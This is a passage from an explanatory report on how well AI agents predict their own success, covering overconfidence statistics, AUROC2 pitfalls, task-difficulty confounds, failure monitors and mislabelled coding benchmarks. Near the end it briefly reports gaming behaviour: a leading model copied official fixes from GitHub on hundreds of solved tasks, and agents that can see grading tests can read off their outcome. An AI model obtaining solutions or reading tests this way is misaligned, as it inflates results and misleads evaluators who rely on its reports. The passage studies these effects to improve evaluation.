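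The gradient is still useful to people who rely on these models. On the full set of questions, GPT-4o's fitted accuracy is 80% when its stated confidence is 100%, but only about 54% when its stated confidence is 90%. A small drop in its stated confidence is therefore a serious warning that an answer may be wrong.

### Sorting runs by their outcome

An evaluator with a single agent can make a related mistake by measuring overconfidence separately on the agent's successes and failures. Suppose a perfectly calibrated agent says 80% before each of 100 tasks. It fails 20 of them, and on those it looks 80 points overconfident, because it said 80% and the outcome was 0. On the 80 it completes, it looks 20 points underconfident. The two errors cancel over all 100 tasks, since 20 × 80 equals 80 × 20.

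More generally, the overall gap between average confidence and the success rate is:

overall gap = (share of failures) × (mean confidence on failures) − (share of successes) × (100% − mean confidence on successes)

If failure is scored as 0 and success as 1, an agent can't be underconfident about a failure or overconfident about a success, because its stated probability of success always lies between the two. A report that covers only failures will therefore make any agent look overconfident if it ever failed after giving itself some chance of success.

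Kaddour and colleagues sorted their coding agents' runs in this way. Across all three models and all the ways of asking, the agents put the chance of success at 70% or higher in 62% of their predictions on failed runs, but below 30% in only 11% of their predictions on successful runs. They call this asymmetry striking, with agents about 5.5 times as likely to predict success confidently on a failing task as to doubt a successful one.

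The ratio alone is not evidence of bias. The calibrated agent that always predicts 80% would have an even more extreme ratio, because all its predictions on failures are above 70% and none of its predictions on successes are below 30%. If a calibrated agent succeeded on 28% of its runs and always predicted 28%, all of its successes would instead count as underconfident and none of its failures would count as overconfident.

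However, we can work out how large the first figure could be without any overconfidence. The three models succeeded on 28% of their runs on average, so out of 100 runs, 28 succeed and 72 fail. If a calibrated agent gives some of those runs at least a 70% chance of success, at least 70% of them must succeed. With only 28 successes, there can be at most 40 such runs, of which at most 12 fail. A calibrated agent could therefore predict 70% or more on at most 12 of its 72 failures, or 17%.

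The observed 62% is far above this limit. The figure was 72% when the agents reviewed the patch in the ordinary way, and still 45% when Kaddour and colleagues told them to look for bugs. So the figure supports the claim of overconfidence, but only because the success rate was low.

The simplest evidence for that claim is the gap between the average prediction and the success rate. Both are calculated over all the runs, so the gap can't be an artifact of sorting runs by outcome. For Kaddour and colleagues' three models, the gap was 34 to 55 points after ordinary review.

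### Benchmarks made of failures

A benchmark's builder may sort tasks by outcome before the evaluation starts. A common way to make a test harder is to run existing models on a large pool of tasks and keep the ones they fail. Suppose a pool has 100 tasks, and an agent succeeds 80% of the time on half of them and 40% of the time on the other half. Its average success rate is 60%. If it gives itself a 60% chance of success on every task, it is perfectly calibrated on the pool as a whole.

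In a single run of each task, we would expect this agent to fail 10 of the easier tasks and 30 of the harder ones. If the benchmark consists of those 40 failed tasks, the agent's score on the original runs is zero by definition, and it looks 60 points overconfident. In new runs, which are a fairer test, the agent would succeed on 8 of the easier tasks and 12 of the harder ones. That is half of the 40, so it would look 10 points overconfident.

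The remaining 10 points come from real ignorance, since the agent does not know which tasks are harder for it. An agent that said 80% on the easier tasks and 40% on the harder ones would average 50% on the benchmark and have no gap. But the first agent's overconfidence on the benchmark would be weak evidence of how it behaves on ordinary work, where its confidence matches its success rate.

Selection also makes comparisons between models unfair. Suppose a second agent is equally good overall and also reports 60% confidence on every task, but finds different tasks hard. The 40 tasks are no harder than average for this agent, so it succeeds on 60% of them and looks calibrated. The first agent appears more overconfident only because the builder used its failures to choose the tasks.

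In Sun and colleagues' data, o1's overconfidence depended on the choice of questions. For the comparison with people, they manually chose 2,000 unambiguous questions. On these, o1's accuracy was 81% instead of 73%, while its average confidence was only one point higher, so its overconfidence fell from 22 points to 15 without any change in the model.

The tasks in Kaddour and colleagues' study came from a benchmark on which leading models at the time solved only 23% to 44% of the tasks. Their agents were clearly overconfident on those tasks, but the gap between their confidence and their success rate may differ on other benchmarks. An agent that always estimates a 75% chance of success would be overconfident by 40 percentage points on a benchmark where it succeeds 35% of the time, and underconfident by 10 points on one where it succeeds 85% of the time.

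The choice of questions affects sensitivity too. Moran and Whiting found that the relationship between confidence and performance collapsed once they removed the questions on which all their models agreed. Most of these were trivial or impossible for every model, so success on them was easiest to predict. A benchmark without such questions will make the same models look worse at predicting their own success.

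The same artifact can appear when a researcher selects models or prompts instead of tasks. Suppose 20 prompts all leave an agent exactly 20 points overconfident. With 100 runs for each, chance would shift each measured value by about 5 points, and the worst of the 20 would average about 29. If the researcher rewrites that prompt and tests it again, the figure will probably fall to about 20, even if the new wording does nothing. Retesting the old prompt alongside the new one would reveal this, because the old prompt's figure would probably fall by about the same amount.

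### Sorting on one run and scoring on another

An agent can repeat a task with no memory of its first attempt, so the evaluator can sort tasks by the outcome of the first run and take both the confidence and the success label from the second. People remember a test they have taken, so researchers who want to sort them by one test and score them on another usually need a second set of questions.

The table applies this method to the pool of 100 tasks, half of which each agent completes 80% of the time and half 40% of the time. The first agent knows its success rate on each task, the second knows only its average, and the third overestimates each rate by 20 points. The figures are the expected overconfidence, in percentage points.

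| | Knows each rate | Knows only the average | Knows each rate, adds 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, easier and harder tasks | 80% and 40% | 60% and 60% | 100% and 60% |
| Tasks failed in run 1, scored on run 1 | +50 | +60 | +70 |
| Tasks completed in run 1, scored on run 1 | −33 | −40 | −13 |
| Tasks failed in run 1, scored on run 2 | 0 | +10 | +20 |
| Tasks completed in run 1, scored on run 2 | 0 | −7 | +20 |

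The agent that knows each rate fails 10 easier and 30 harder tasks in the first run, and its average confidence on those 40 tasks is 50%. Its results from that run make it look 50 points overconfident, because all 40 tasks failed. In the second run, it completes 8 of the 10 easier tasks and 12 of the 30 harder ones, a success rate of 50%, so the apparent overconfidence disappears.

All three agents appear overconfident on failures and underconfident on successes when scored on the first run, but their results differ when scored on the second. The agent with accurate self-knowledge then has no error, and the optimistic agent is 20 points too high on both groups, as it should be.

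Splitting the runs removes the effect of luck but not the effect of flat confidence, so the agent that knows only its average still shows a weak version of the pattern. For the same reason, the gaps would have barely changed if Ghosh and Panday had ranked the models on half the questions and measured overconfidence on the other half.

With more than two runs, an evaluator can estimate each task's success rate and compare the agent's confidence with it. Ten runs give an estimate with a standard error of up to 16 percentage points, which is rough for any one task but enough to distinguish a task the agent nearly always completes from one it nearly always fails. Repeated runs can take a long time, though. Kaddour and colleagues' runs lasted up to about 15 minutes, so ten runs of each of their 100 tasks could take up to 250 hours of agent time per model.

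Repeating a task also shows how much of an agent's failure is due to chance within the run. In Sun and colleagues' six rounds, GPT-4o was either right every time or wrong every time on 92% of the questions, and GPT-3.5 on 88%. Both models ran at a setting that minimises randomness, so other agents may vary more. When outcomes are this stable, a failure after a confident prediction of success is rarely bad luck, because running the task again would usually produce the same failure.

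Comparing confidence with the rate for each task is a stricter test than calibration, which the agent that always says 60% would pass.

### Comparing weak and strong models directly

The dual burden predicts that weak models are worse at telling their successes from their failures. The most direct test is to measure this sensitivity separately for each model and compare the results, which avoids the subtraction that produces the Dunning–Kruger pattern.

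The evidence from these studies is mixed. On Sun and colleagues' full set of questions, the correlation between confidence and correctness was 0.12 for GPT-3.5 and 0.09 for Llama 3.2, the two least accurate models, and between 0.24 and 0.28 for the other three. This is better evidence for the dual burden than the gradient is. But Llama 3.1 was only two percentage points more accurate than Llama 3.2, and its correlation was three times as high, so accuracy can't fully explain the difference. In Ghosh and Panday's data, the most accurate model had the lowest correlation.

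A fair test has to compare efficiency, because even an ideal judge's sensitivity rises with skill. Servajean and Servajean's experiments come closest to such a test. They measured efficiency with M-ratios, which showed no clear relationship with skill.

Moran and Whiting asked each of their 20 models in advance whether it could answer a question, then compared pairs of models on the questions where one said yes and the other said no. If the models' predictions reflected their own strengths, the one that said yes should have done better. It did so barely more often than chance, and even this small advantage disappeared once they accounted for differences in the models' overall performance. The models seemed to agree on which factual questions were hard and to differ mainly in how readily they said yes.

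These were yes/no forecasts, so the result does not rule out that a model can judge its work after doing it. Mathematics seemed to be an exception, but only when one model in the pair had been trained to reason and the other had not. The reasoning models were trying to solve the problem before answering the question about their confidence. A comparison between a weak and a strong model therefore needs to give both the same opportunity to work on the task before they predict whether they will succeed. Otherwise, the stronger model's apparent self-knowledge may be a first attempt at the answer.

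## Task difficulty and run length as false signs of self-knowledge

An agent can get a high AUROC2, the area under the type-2 ROC curve, by recognising which tasks are hard, even if it cannot tell a good attempt from a bad one. Suppose an agent attempts two tasks 100 times each. On the easy task, it succeeds in 90% of runs and always states 90% confidence. On the hard task, it succeeds in 10% of runs and always states 10% confidence.

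| Success and failure compared | Pairs | Order |
|---|---|---|
| Success on the easy task, failure on the hard one | 90 × 90 = 8,100 | Right |
| Success on the hard task, failure on the easy one | 10 × 10 = 100 | Wrong |
| Both from the same task | 2 × 90 × 10 = 1,800 | Tied |

Counting ties as half gives an area of (8,100 + 900) / 10,000 = 0.90. The agent is also perfectly calibrated. But if we compare only runs of the same task, every pair is tied and the area is 0.5. A user can tell from the agent's confidence which task is risky, but not which ten runs of the easy task failed.

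In this example, 18% of the pairs come from the same task, and that share shrinks as tasks are added. In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) studied large collections of agent runs with repeated attempts. They found that over 99.9% of the pairs were of runs from different tasks or different models. They also scored each run by how often the same model had failed the same task on its other runs. This score uses no information from the run itself, yet its area on one collection was 0.945. Published systems for predicting agent failure often report areas of 0.85 to 0.94.

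If the agent attempts each task only once, no pairs come from the same task. Bulut (2026) points out in *It's the Problem, Not the Path* that even a high area then cannot show that a predictor has detected anything about the attempt itself. Bulut rebuilt a published result in which a simple classifier predicted whether a model would solve a maths problem, using the model's internal state four tokens (words or parts of words) into its solution. The classifier's area was 0.849, but it fell to 0.496 when Bulut compared only solutions to the same problem.

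### Four versions of the area

*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) defines four versions of the area for agents that state their confidence at every step. Each step gets the success label of the whole run.

| Version | What it compares | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | Any step of a successful run with any step of a failed run | Does confidence separate successes from failures, for whatever reason? |
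| Between-task | The same steps, but with each confidence replaced by the average for its task | Does the agent know which tasks it tends to fail? |
| Within-task | Steps of successful and failed runs of the same task | Does confidence separate good attempts at a task from bad ones? |
| Depth-matched within-task | The same, but only at the same step number | Does it still do so when the length of the run cannot help? |

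In the two-task example, the pooled and between-task areas are both 0.90, and the within-task area is 0.5. The within-task versions can use only tasks on which the agent succeeded at least once and failed at least once. If it succeeds on a task 90% of the time, six attempts include both a success and a failure only about 47% of the time.

The depth-matched version is necessary because failed runs often last longer. Suppose an agent attempts one task twice, succeeding after 10 steps and failing after 50. Its confidence starts at 90% and falls by one point at every step, regardless of how the run is going. Confidence in the last 40 steps of the failed run is lower than at any step of the successful run, so the within-task area is 0.90. But at each step that both runs reach, their confidence is the same, so the depth-matched area is 0.5.

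Hathidara found a similar result when testing a small language model on simulated household chores. The model succeeded on 20% of its runs, but successful runs made up only about 6% of all steps, so failed runs must have been about four times as long. A score based only on the step number had a pooled area of 0.82 and a within-task area of 0.75. The model's own confidence did worse on both, at 0.74 and 0.65.

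A long run can be a real sign of trouble, but a user can count steps without asking the agent. Run length is also an unreliable sign. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) found that the link between length and success in coding runs reverses depending on whether the analysis holds the agent or the task's difficulty fixed.

The timing of the question can also reveal how long a run will be. If a researcher asks for a prediction a quarter of the way through each run, the full length is four times the number of steps so far. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues rebuilt a published failure predictor and got an area of 0.63 at the quarter mark. When they used a fixed step number instead, with about as much of the run to read, the area was 0.57.

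### Training an agent to forecast its outcome

Hathidara mainly asked whether training could teach an agent to predict its own success. The agent, based on the small open model Qwen2.5-7B, worked in three text environments: ALFWorld (household chores), TextWorld (text adventure games) and WebShop (online shopping). At every step it chose an action and stated the probability that the whole run would succeed. The training reward included a term based on the Brier score.

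In one set of experiments, the agent learned from recorded runs. The table gives pooled areas on recordings that it had not trained on.

| | ALFWorld | TextWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence before training | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| Confidence after training | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Step number and output length alone | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Trained confidence with those two removed | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
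| Untrained confidence with those two removed | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

Training raised the area in all three environments, but in ALFWorld and TextWorld the trained agent's confidence predicted success less well than step number and output length did. Hathidara then used a regression to remove the part of the confidence that those two numbers explained. The remainder still predicted success for the trained agent but was close to chance for the untrained one, so training had taught the agent more than to track length. The agent could still have learned only about task difficulty, because each task had only one recorded run. The WebShop areas are also uncertain because they depend on only about 20 successes.

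Hathidara also trained the agent on its own live runs in ALFWorld, with six attempts per task, to separate task difficulty from knowledge of the attempt. The table compares the untrained agent with four versions trained with different variants of the reward. In the first three steps, step number alone does no better than chance (an area of 0.50), so run length can't explain the results for those steps.

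| Area in ALFWorld | Untrained | Trained versions |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled, first step | 0.56 | 0.64 to 0.70 |
| Pooled, first three steps | 0.69 | 0.74 to 0.79 |
| Between-task, first three steps | 0.83 | 0.85 to 0.90 |
| Within-task, first three steps | 0.61 | 0.59 to 0.66 |
| Depth-matched within-task, all steps | 0.63 | 0.61 to 0.69 |

The pooled area over the first three steps rose significantly for all four versions. The within-task area over the same steps, which Hathidara had chosen in advance as the main test, did not rise significantly for any of them. Hathidara concludes that the agent learned to recognise which tasks it would fail, rather than which attempts at a given task would fail.

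The first step gives the clearest evidence for this. Every attempt at a task starts from the same situation, so confidence at that step can differ only because of the task or the agent's choice of first action. In a check on 64 tasks with randomness turned off, the untrained agent gave a first-step confidence of exactly 50% every time. After training, its first estimate separated easier tasks from harder ones.

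The evidence is weaker on whether training improved the agent's knowledge of its attempts. The before-and-after comparisons used only 7 to 13 tasks, so they could have missed a modest improvement. The untrained agent already had some of this knowledge, since its depth-matched area of 0.63 was reliably above chance.

TextWorld, an apparent exception, gives only weak evidence that the trained agent could foresee which attempts would fail. On the tasks that allowed a comparison, training raised the within-task area by 0.27 at the first step and by 0.07 over the first three steps, and both gains were statistically significant. But across all usable tasks, the area over the first three steps rose only from 0.48 to 0.51, which is about chance. A control agent that Hathidara rewarded for stating its confidence in the right format, but not for its accuracy, reached 0.52.

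Training also reduced the calibration error in ALFWorld from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. Hathidara acknowledges that much of this reduction came from the agent learning that success was rare. Its average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%.

### Predictions made before the attempt

A prediction made before a run starts can't contain information about how that attempt will go. Its within-task area should therefore be 0.5, apart from chance variation, and any sensitivity it has must come from the task. So the areas of 0.53 to 0.64 that Kaddour and colleagues found for predictions made before coding runs measure how well the models recognised difficulty.

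Barkan and colleagues asked models to predict their success on 1,140 short Python tasks and warned them that failure would be a very serious mistake. Claude models with greater general capability appeared better at telling which tasks they could solve, but the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend.

A model whose predictions beat chance may know its own abilities, or it may only know which Python tasks are hard for models in general. The contract experiment by Barkan and colleagues can't distinguish the two, because it used 271 tasks that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed. A model that knew exactly which tasks are generally hard, and nothing about itself, would have made every decision correctly. The other 676 tasks would test self-knowledge better, since only some of the models solved each one.

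In another experiment, ten models worked on 499 longer software tasks and estimated their chance of success after every tool call. Only four separated successes from failures significantly better at the end than after the first call. The Claude Sonnet models improved at first, then got worse than they had been at the start. They quickly became confident on tasks they went on to solve, but their confidence on the tasks they failed also slowly rose.

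Run length may have contributed to that decline. Barkan and colleagues compared tasks at the same step number, but when a run ended early, they carried its last estimate forward. If a model grows more confident with every step and its failed runs last longer, its confidence in those runs keeps rising after the successful runs have ended, which narrows the gap between them. The models also attempted each task only once, so we can't tell whether the early improvement came from noticing how the attempt was going or from learning how hard the task was.

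### Outside predictors

An agent's self-assessment is useful only if the user can't get the same information more easily elsewhere. One alternative is to predict success from the task itself, as *Agent psychometrics* (2026) does for coding tasks. It uses features such as the problem statement, the code and the tests, and does not require running the agent on the task. According to Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues, its area was 0.841 on new tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the collection that Barkan and colleagues used for their longer tasks. With the problem statement alone, the area was 0.786.

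Another alternative is to predict success from a record of the run. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) of Salesforce built such a predictor from 48 features. Most describe how the probabilities the model gave to its own words varied within and between steps. Others describe the run's structure, such as the number of steps. A logistic regression, fitted on runs with known outcomes, turns these features into a probability of success. The table compares the version with the fewest features to the agent's stated confidence on three sets of questions: SimpleQA (facts), GPQA (graduate-level science) and HLE (very hard questions from many fields).

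| | SimpleQA | GPQA | HLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area, stated confidence | 0.655 | 0.593 | 0.614 |
| Area, outside predictor | 0.752 | 0.706 | 0.644 |
| ECE, stated confidence | 0.121 | 0.454 | 0.656 |
| ECE, outside predictor | 0.068 | 0.102 | 0.031 |

Comparing ECE is unfair because the predictor had learned from labelled runs and the agent had not. Recalibration would probably remove much of the difference in ECE, so the gap of 0.03 to 0.11 in area is more meaningful.

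Part of the predictor's advantage may come from reflecting task difficulty, since Zhang, Xiong and Wu describe features such as step count as indicators of how complex a task is. The predictor also uses the model's word probabilities, which a reader of the transcript can't see. Its advantage therefore does not mean that an outsider knows more than the agent. The agent may have produced useful signals that its stated confidence didn't reflect.

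Beating an outside predictor is a demanding test, because a self-assessment could be less accurate overall and still add information. A researcher can check this by fitting a predictor on outside information and seeing whether adding the self-assessment improves the predictions. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues did something similar with features of the run instead of self-assessments. On one collection, a model's record on its other attempts at the task gave an area of 0.894, and the current run gave 0.726. Combining the two gave 0.923, slightly better than the record alone.

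They also found that stronger models' failures were harder to predict. Among 17 models, the within-task area was 0.83 for the weakest and 0.44 and 0.49 for the two strongest. A self-assessment that separated good attempts from bad ones would be especially valuable for strong models, if their failures leave any sign.

### Does an agent know more about itself than another model does?

Recognising difficulty can be a form of self-knowledge if the agent knows which tasks are hard for it in particular. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) proposes a test for this kind of claim. A model with *privileged access* to its own state should judge that state better than another model with the same outside information. Applying this test to agents would mean giving another model the same task and run log, then comparing how well the two predict the outcome.

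In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict which exam questions each of the two would get right. When they were given only the question, they did about equally well at predicting either model's success. When they were also given the answer, Qwen predicted Llama's success better than Llama did. Qwen scored higher on the exam (84% against 78%), so it was probably better at spotting wrong answers. An agent with some private knowledge of itself can therefore still lose this test to a model with more knowledge of the task, so a fair comparison needs models of similar skill.

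Shared difficulty can also hide private knowledge. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to predict a model's success from its own internal state or from another model's. Across all questions, the model's own state was not a consistently better predictor. But on roughly 80% of the factual questions, the models were either both right or both wrong, so a sign that one would succeed was usually a sign that the other would too.

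Ashuach and colleagues then looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. A model's own state now predicted success better on factual questions, but not in mathematics. They suggest that models differ in which facts they can recall, whereas the difficulty of a maths problem depends mostly on the problem. The factual advantage was small, at 0.015 to 0.034 in area for three models in one version of the analysis. It was also found in internal states, and a model might not use that information when it states its confidence.

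Studies disagree on how well models predict their own behaviour, as opposed to their success. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models saw a record of their past behaviour and predicted their behaviour in new tests. Their predictions correlated with what they did at 0.19, while those of another model given the same record correlated at 0.28. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two small models to predict their own and each other's responses to altered prompts, and neither was better at predicting itself. But *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its answers helped others predict its behaviour more than other models' explanations did, even when those models were stronger.

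Together, these results make a large self-knowledge advantage unlikely for short questions, though a small one may exist for recalled facts. They are weaker evidence about agents, because an agent that has just finished a long run may have information that isn't in its log, such as a guess it made in hidden reasoning. A direct test would need several attempts at each task and an outside model of similar skill that reads the full log. Comparing the two models' within-task areas would show whether the agent could judge its own attempts better than the outside model could.

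### When recognising difficulty is enough

For many decisions, users need accurate warnings and have no reason to care whether the warnings come from self-knowledge. In the two-task example, a user with time to check 100 of the 200 runs would start with those at 10% confidence and find 90 of the 100 failures. Checking 100 runs at random would find about 50.

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested the value of difficulty information by replaying recorded runs of 500 coding tasks with a limit of two million tokens in total. Attempting the tasks in order solved 53 of them. A method that favoured tasks likely to succeed with few tokens, based partly on another model's results, solved 162. The comparison is somewhat generous because the method was also given each task's average token use in advance, but knowing which tasks were hard clearly helped a lot.

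On a similar collection, adding a monitor to the task-choosing method to stop runs that looked likely to fail left the number of solved tasks about the same or slightly lower. In simulations, stopping runs early became worthwhile only when the monitor's within-task area reached about 0.84 to 0.93, depending on the budget. Existing monitors reached 0.50 to 0.55 early in a run.

Even when the user only needs to know how difficult a task is, the agent may not be the best source. A predictor based on the task description or past results can give a similar warning, and it doesn't depend on what the agent reports. Training also didn't make Hathidara's agent more useful for choosing tasks. When it attempted only the half of the tasks with the highest early confidence, it succeeded on 35 to 36% of them, compared with 36% for the untrained agent.

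Recognising difficulty does not help a user who has already chosen the task and must decide which attempt to keep. In the two-task example, ten of the 100 runs of the hard task succeeded, but the agent stated 10% confidence on all 100, so the user would have to check about nine runs, on average, to find one that worked.

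## Wrong success labels and small samples

Success labels come from tests, graders and people, and some labels are wrong. Some errors only make an agent's self-knowledge look weaker than it is. Others can make useless confidence look informative, or change which of two models scores higher. Chance can do the same when an evaluation has few tasks.

### Label errors unrelated to confidence

Suppose the tests label 40 of an agent's 100 runs as successes and 60 as failures. Four of the labelled successes contain a bug that the tests missed, and 12 of the labelled failures are correct patches. Let α be the share of labelled successes that are really failures (4/40, or 0.1), and let β be the share of labelled failures that are really successes (12/60, or 0.2).

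AUROC2 compares a random labelled success with a random labelled failure. Suppose the agent's true area is 0.75 and the label errors are unrelated to its confidence. In 72% of pairs (0.9 × 0.8), both labels are right, and the labelled success has the higher rating 75% of the time. In 2% of pairs (0.1 × 0.2), both labels are wrong, so the labelled success has the higher rating 25% of the time. In the other 26%, the two runs had the same true outcome, and each is equally likely to have the higher rating. The measured area is 0.72 × 0.75 + 0.02 × 0.25 + 0.26 × 0.5 = 0.675.

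Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, prove the general rule, which we can write as:

measured area − 0.5 = (1 − α − β) × (true area − 0.5)

Here the distance from chance is multiplied by 0.7, falling from 0.25 to 0.175. Even an agent that rated every real success above every real failure would score 0.85. The wrong labels also distort measured bias. This agent really succeeded on 48 runs (36 + 12), so its mean overconfidence looks 8 points higher than it is.

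If a researcher compares several confidence measures on the same runs, all of them shrink by the same factor and their expected order stays the same. But the factor can differ between agents, even when the same check grades them. The table shows three agents, each with a true area of 0.75, graded by a check that wrongly fails 20% of good work and wrongly passes 10% of bad work.

| True success rate | 10% | 50% | 90% |
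|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled success rate | 17% | 45% | 73% |
| Labelled successes that really failed (α) | 53% | 11% | 1% |
| Labelled failures that really succeeded (β) | 2% | 18% | 67% |
| Measured area | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.58 |

The weakest agent does so much bad work that the 10% the check wrongly passes (9 runs in 100) outnumbers the good work that passes (8 runs in 100). The strongest agent rarely fails, so most of its labelled failures are good work that the check rejected. This second problem grows as agents improve. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) observe in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* that a growing share of agents' remaining failures comes from faults in the tasks.

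### Label errors linked to confidence

When label errors are linked to confidence, they can raise the area under the ROC curve instead of lowering it. Suppose an agent succeeds on 50 of 100 runs and is highly confident on half of its successes and half of its failures, so its confidence does not distinguish the two. The tests wrongly pass 10 of the 25 confident failures, perhaps because the agent is most confident in patches that handle the ordinary cases the tests cover. High confidence then accompanies 35 of the 60 labelled successes and 15 of the 40 labelled failures, and the area rises from 0.50 to 0.60.

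Cacioli found errors of this kind in the trivia study after withdrawing its M-ratios. The grading program looked for an exact or very close match in a list of accepted answers. It often rejected a right answer inside a longer sentence, and some models wrote longer answers than others. Compared with 1,200 human judgments, the program had missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's. Cacioli changed it to accept any response that contains a listed answer word for word, and recalculated everything.

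| Before → after correction | Accuracy | AUROC2 | Normalised metacognitive information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, base | 43% → 48% | 0.839 → 0.847 | 0.29 → 0.30 |
| Mistral-7B | 43% → 56% | 0.855 → 0.792 | 0.33 → 0.21 |
| Llama-3-8B, instruction-tuned | 54% → 58% | 0.831 → 0.833 | 0.28 → 0.26 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60% → 63% | 0.747 → 0.760 | 0.14 → 0.15 |

Mistral gained 13 points of accuracy and fell from first to third on metacognitive information. The other three models' areas rose slightly, as the formula predicts when labeling errors are unrelated to confidence. Mistral's area fell, so its wrong labels had been inflating it. This may be because Mistral assigned lower probabilities to the words of its longer answers, so the program mostly rejected right answers that already had low confidence.

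With the old labels, more accurate models had less informative confidence, with a perfect rank correlation of −1.00. Correcting the labels weakened the correlation to −0.80 on these questions and to zero on a second set, and Cacioli no longer claims an inverse link. Four models are too few to support much of a claim, because a rank correlation of 0.80 or stronger in either direction would turn up a third of the time even if there were no link. The corrected labels are still imperfect. In a further check, people judged that 18% of the answers the new program rejects are right, and this share varies between models by a factor of 2.4.

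Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, show that answer length can create a false signal. They tested eight ways of measuring a model's uncertainty and scored the answers with seven common methods. Changing only the scoring method changed which uncertainty measure came out best. Answer length, used as an uncertainty measure, did about as well as real measures when the scoring relied on word overlap, but came last when another language model judged the answers. Santilli and colleagues recommend using a language model as the judge, after checking its verdicts against human ones. They warn that if the same model supplies both the verdict and the confidence, its errors may coincide and inflate the result. The same problem arises when a copy of an agent grades that agent's work.

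The link is closest when the agent can see the tests that decide its label. If it runs them and reports 100% when they pass and 0% when they fail, its measured area is 1, however bad the tests are. With the check from the earlier table, its true area would be 0.85. Kaddour and colleagues gave their estimating agents read-only access partly to keep them from seeing test results.

Agents can also get this information in less obvious ways. Dan and colleagues recorded 22 tasks whose main fault was that the instructions gave away details of the tests or the solution. They also found that a leading model had copied the official fix from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, only 237 of those successes remained. Blocking the network doesn't remove what a model remembers from training. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes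 a test that required a parameter name the task never mentioned, which GPT-5.2 recalled from the software's release notes. An agent that recognises the official fix has good reason to be confident, but that confidence is poor evidence of how well it judges its own work.

### How often coding benchmarks mislabel runs

Estimates of α for coding tasks are high. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) wrote stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified and reran 11,041 patches from 30 leading agents that had passed the original tests. The new tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 20%. In one task, 25 patches failed to convert a database password to text. The original tests missed this error because they only tried passwords that were already text. The top agent's success rate fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and its rank fell to fifth.

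Stronger tests lower α, but they can raise β by rejecting good work. *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, a 2026 audit of repair benchmarks, notes that Yu and colleagues had found that new tests in 53 of the 500 tasks were tied to details of the official fix, and had revised or removed those tests before the main evaluation. Some such tests probably remained. *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026) rechecked 90 patches labelled using both sets of tests. Eight of the 60 labelled wrong were right, mostly because a test required an unstated detail such as the name of a helper function, and three of the 30 labelled right were wrong. That gives an α of 0.10 and a β of 0.13, so a true area of 0.75 would be measured as 0.69 even with these improved labels.

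Label errors also vary with task difficulty. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) audited SWE-Gym, a collection of training tasks, and found tests that reject correct work in 74% of the tasks the model never solved, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. When the researchers added the missing requirements to the instructions, the model passed an average of 2.1 more of its eight attempts per task. So an agent that expects to succeed on a task nobody has solved may be right that its patch is correct and wrong only about whether the tests will accept it. Incorrect patches that passed the tests were common at every level of difficulty and made up at least 26% of passing patches overall.

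Most audits count faulty tasks instead of wrong verdicts, so they don't give α and β directly. An unfair test can still label most runs correctly if most patches are bad. OpenAI reviewed 138 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, chosen because its o3 model did not solve them consistently, and found serious faults in 59% of them. It recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but later withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. Dan and colleagues repaired or removed 480 of those 731 tasks, although many of the repairs only changed how the tests ran. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (2026) cites an audit that found flawed outcome checks in seven of ten agent benchmarks.

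Audits can be wrong too. In Dan and colleagues' review, engineers left 45 of 200 flagged tasks unchanged because the reported fault was not real. In a test of automated auditors, counting every flagged task as a detected fault overstated their detection rate by up to 54 percentage points (*Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, 2026).

Kaddour and colleagues took their 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, so wrong labels could explain part of the overconfidence they found. As an extreme case, suppose 30% of the tasks were broken and every run on them produced a good patch that the tests rejected. The true success rates would then be 65% for GPT, 52% for Gemini and 57% for Claude, still below the models' average estimates of 73%, 77% and 61% after ordinary review. The gap is small for Claude, but the extreme case is very unlikely because some broken tasks have tests that are too lenient. The finding of overconfidence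 therefore probably holds, though its size is uncertain.

Evaluators can estimate α and β for their own runs by asking people to recheck a random sample of labelled successes and failures without seeing the agent's confidence. If the error shares differ between high-confidence and low-confidence runs, the formula doesn't apply. Even when it applies, the estimate will be rough. If people recheck 50 labelled successes and 50 labelled failures and find error shares of 10% and 20%, the factor of 0.7 could plausibly be anywhere from 0.56 to 0.84.

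### How many tasks an area needs

Hanley and McNeil published a widely used formula in 1982 for the standard error of an area under the ROC curve. For an area A, based on s successes and f failures, it is the square root of:

[A(1 − A) + (s − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (f − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (s × f)

Q₁ is the chance that two random successes both have higher ratings than one random failure, and Q₂ is the chance that one random success has a higher rating than each of two random failures. Hanley and McNeil approximate Q₁ as A / (2 − A) and Q₂ as 2A² / (1 + A).

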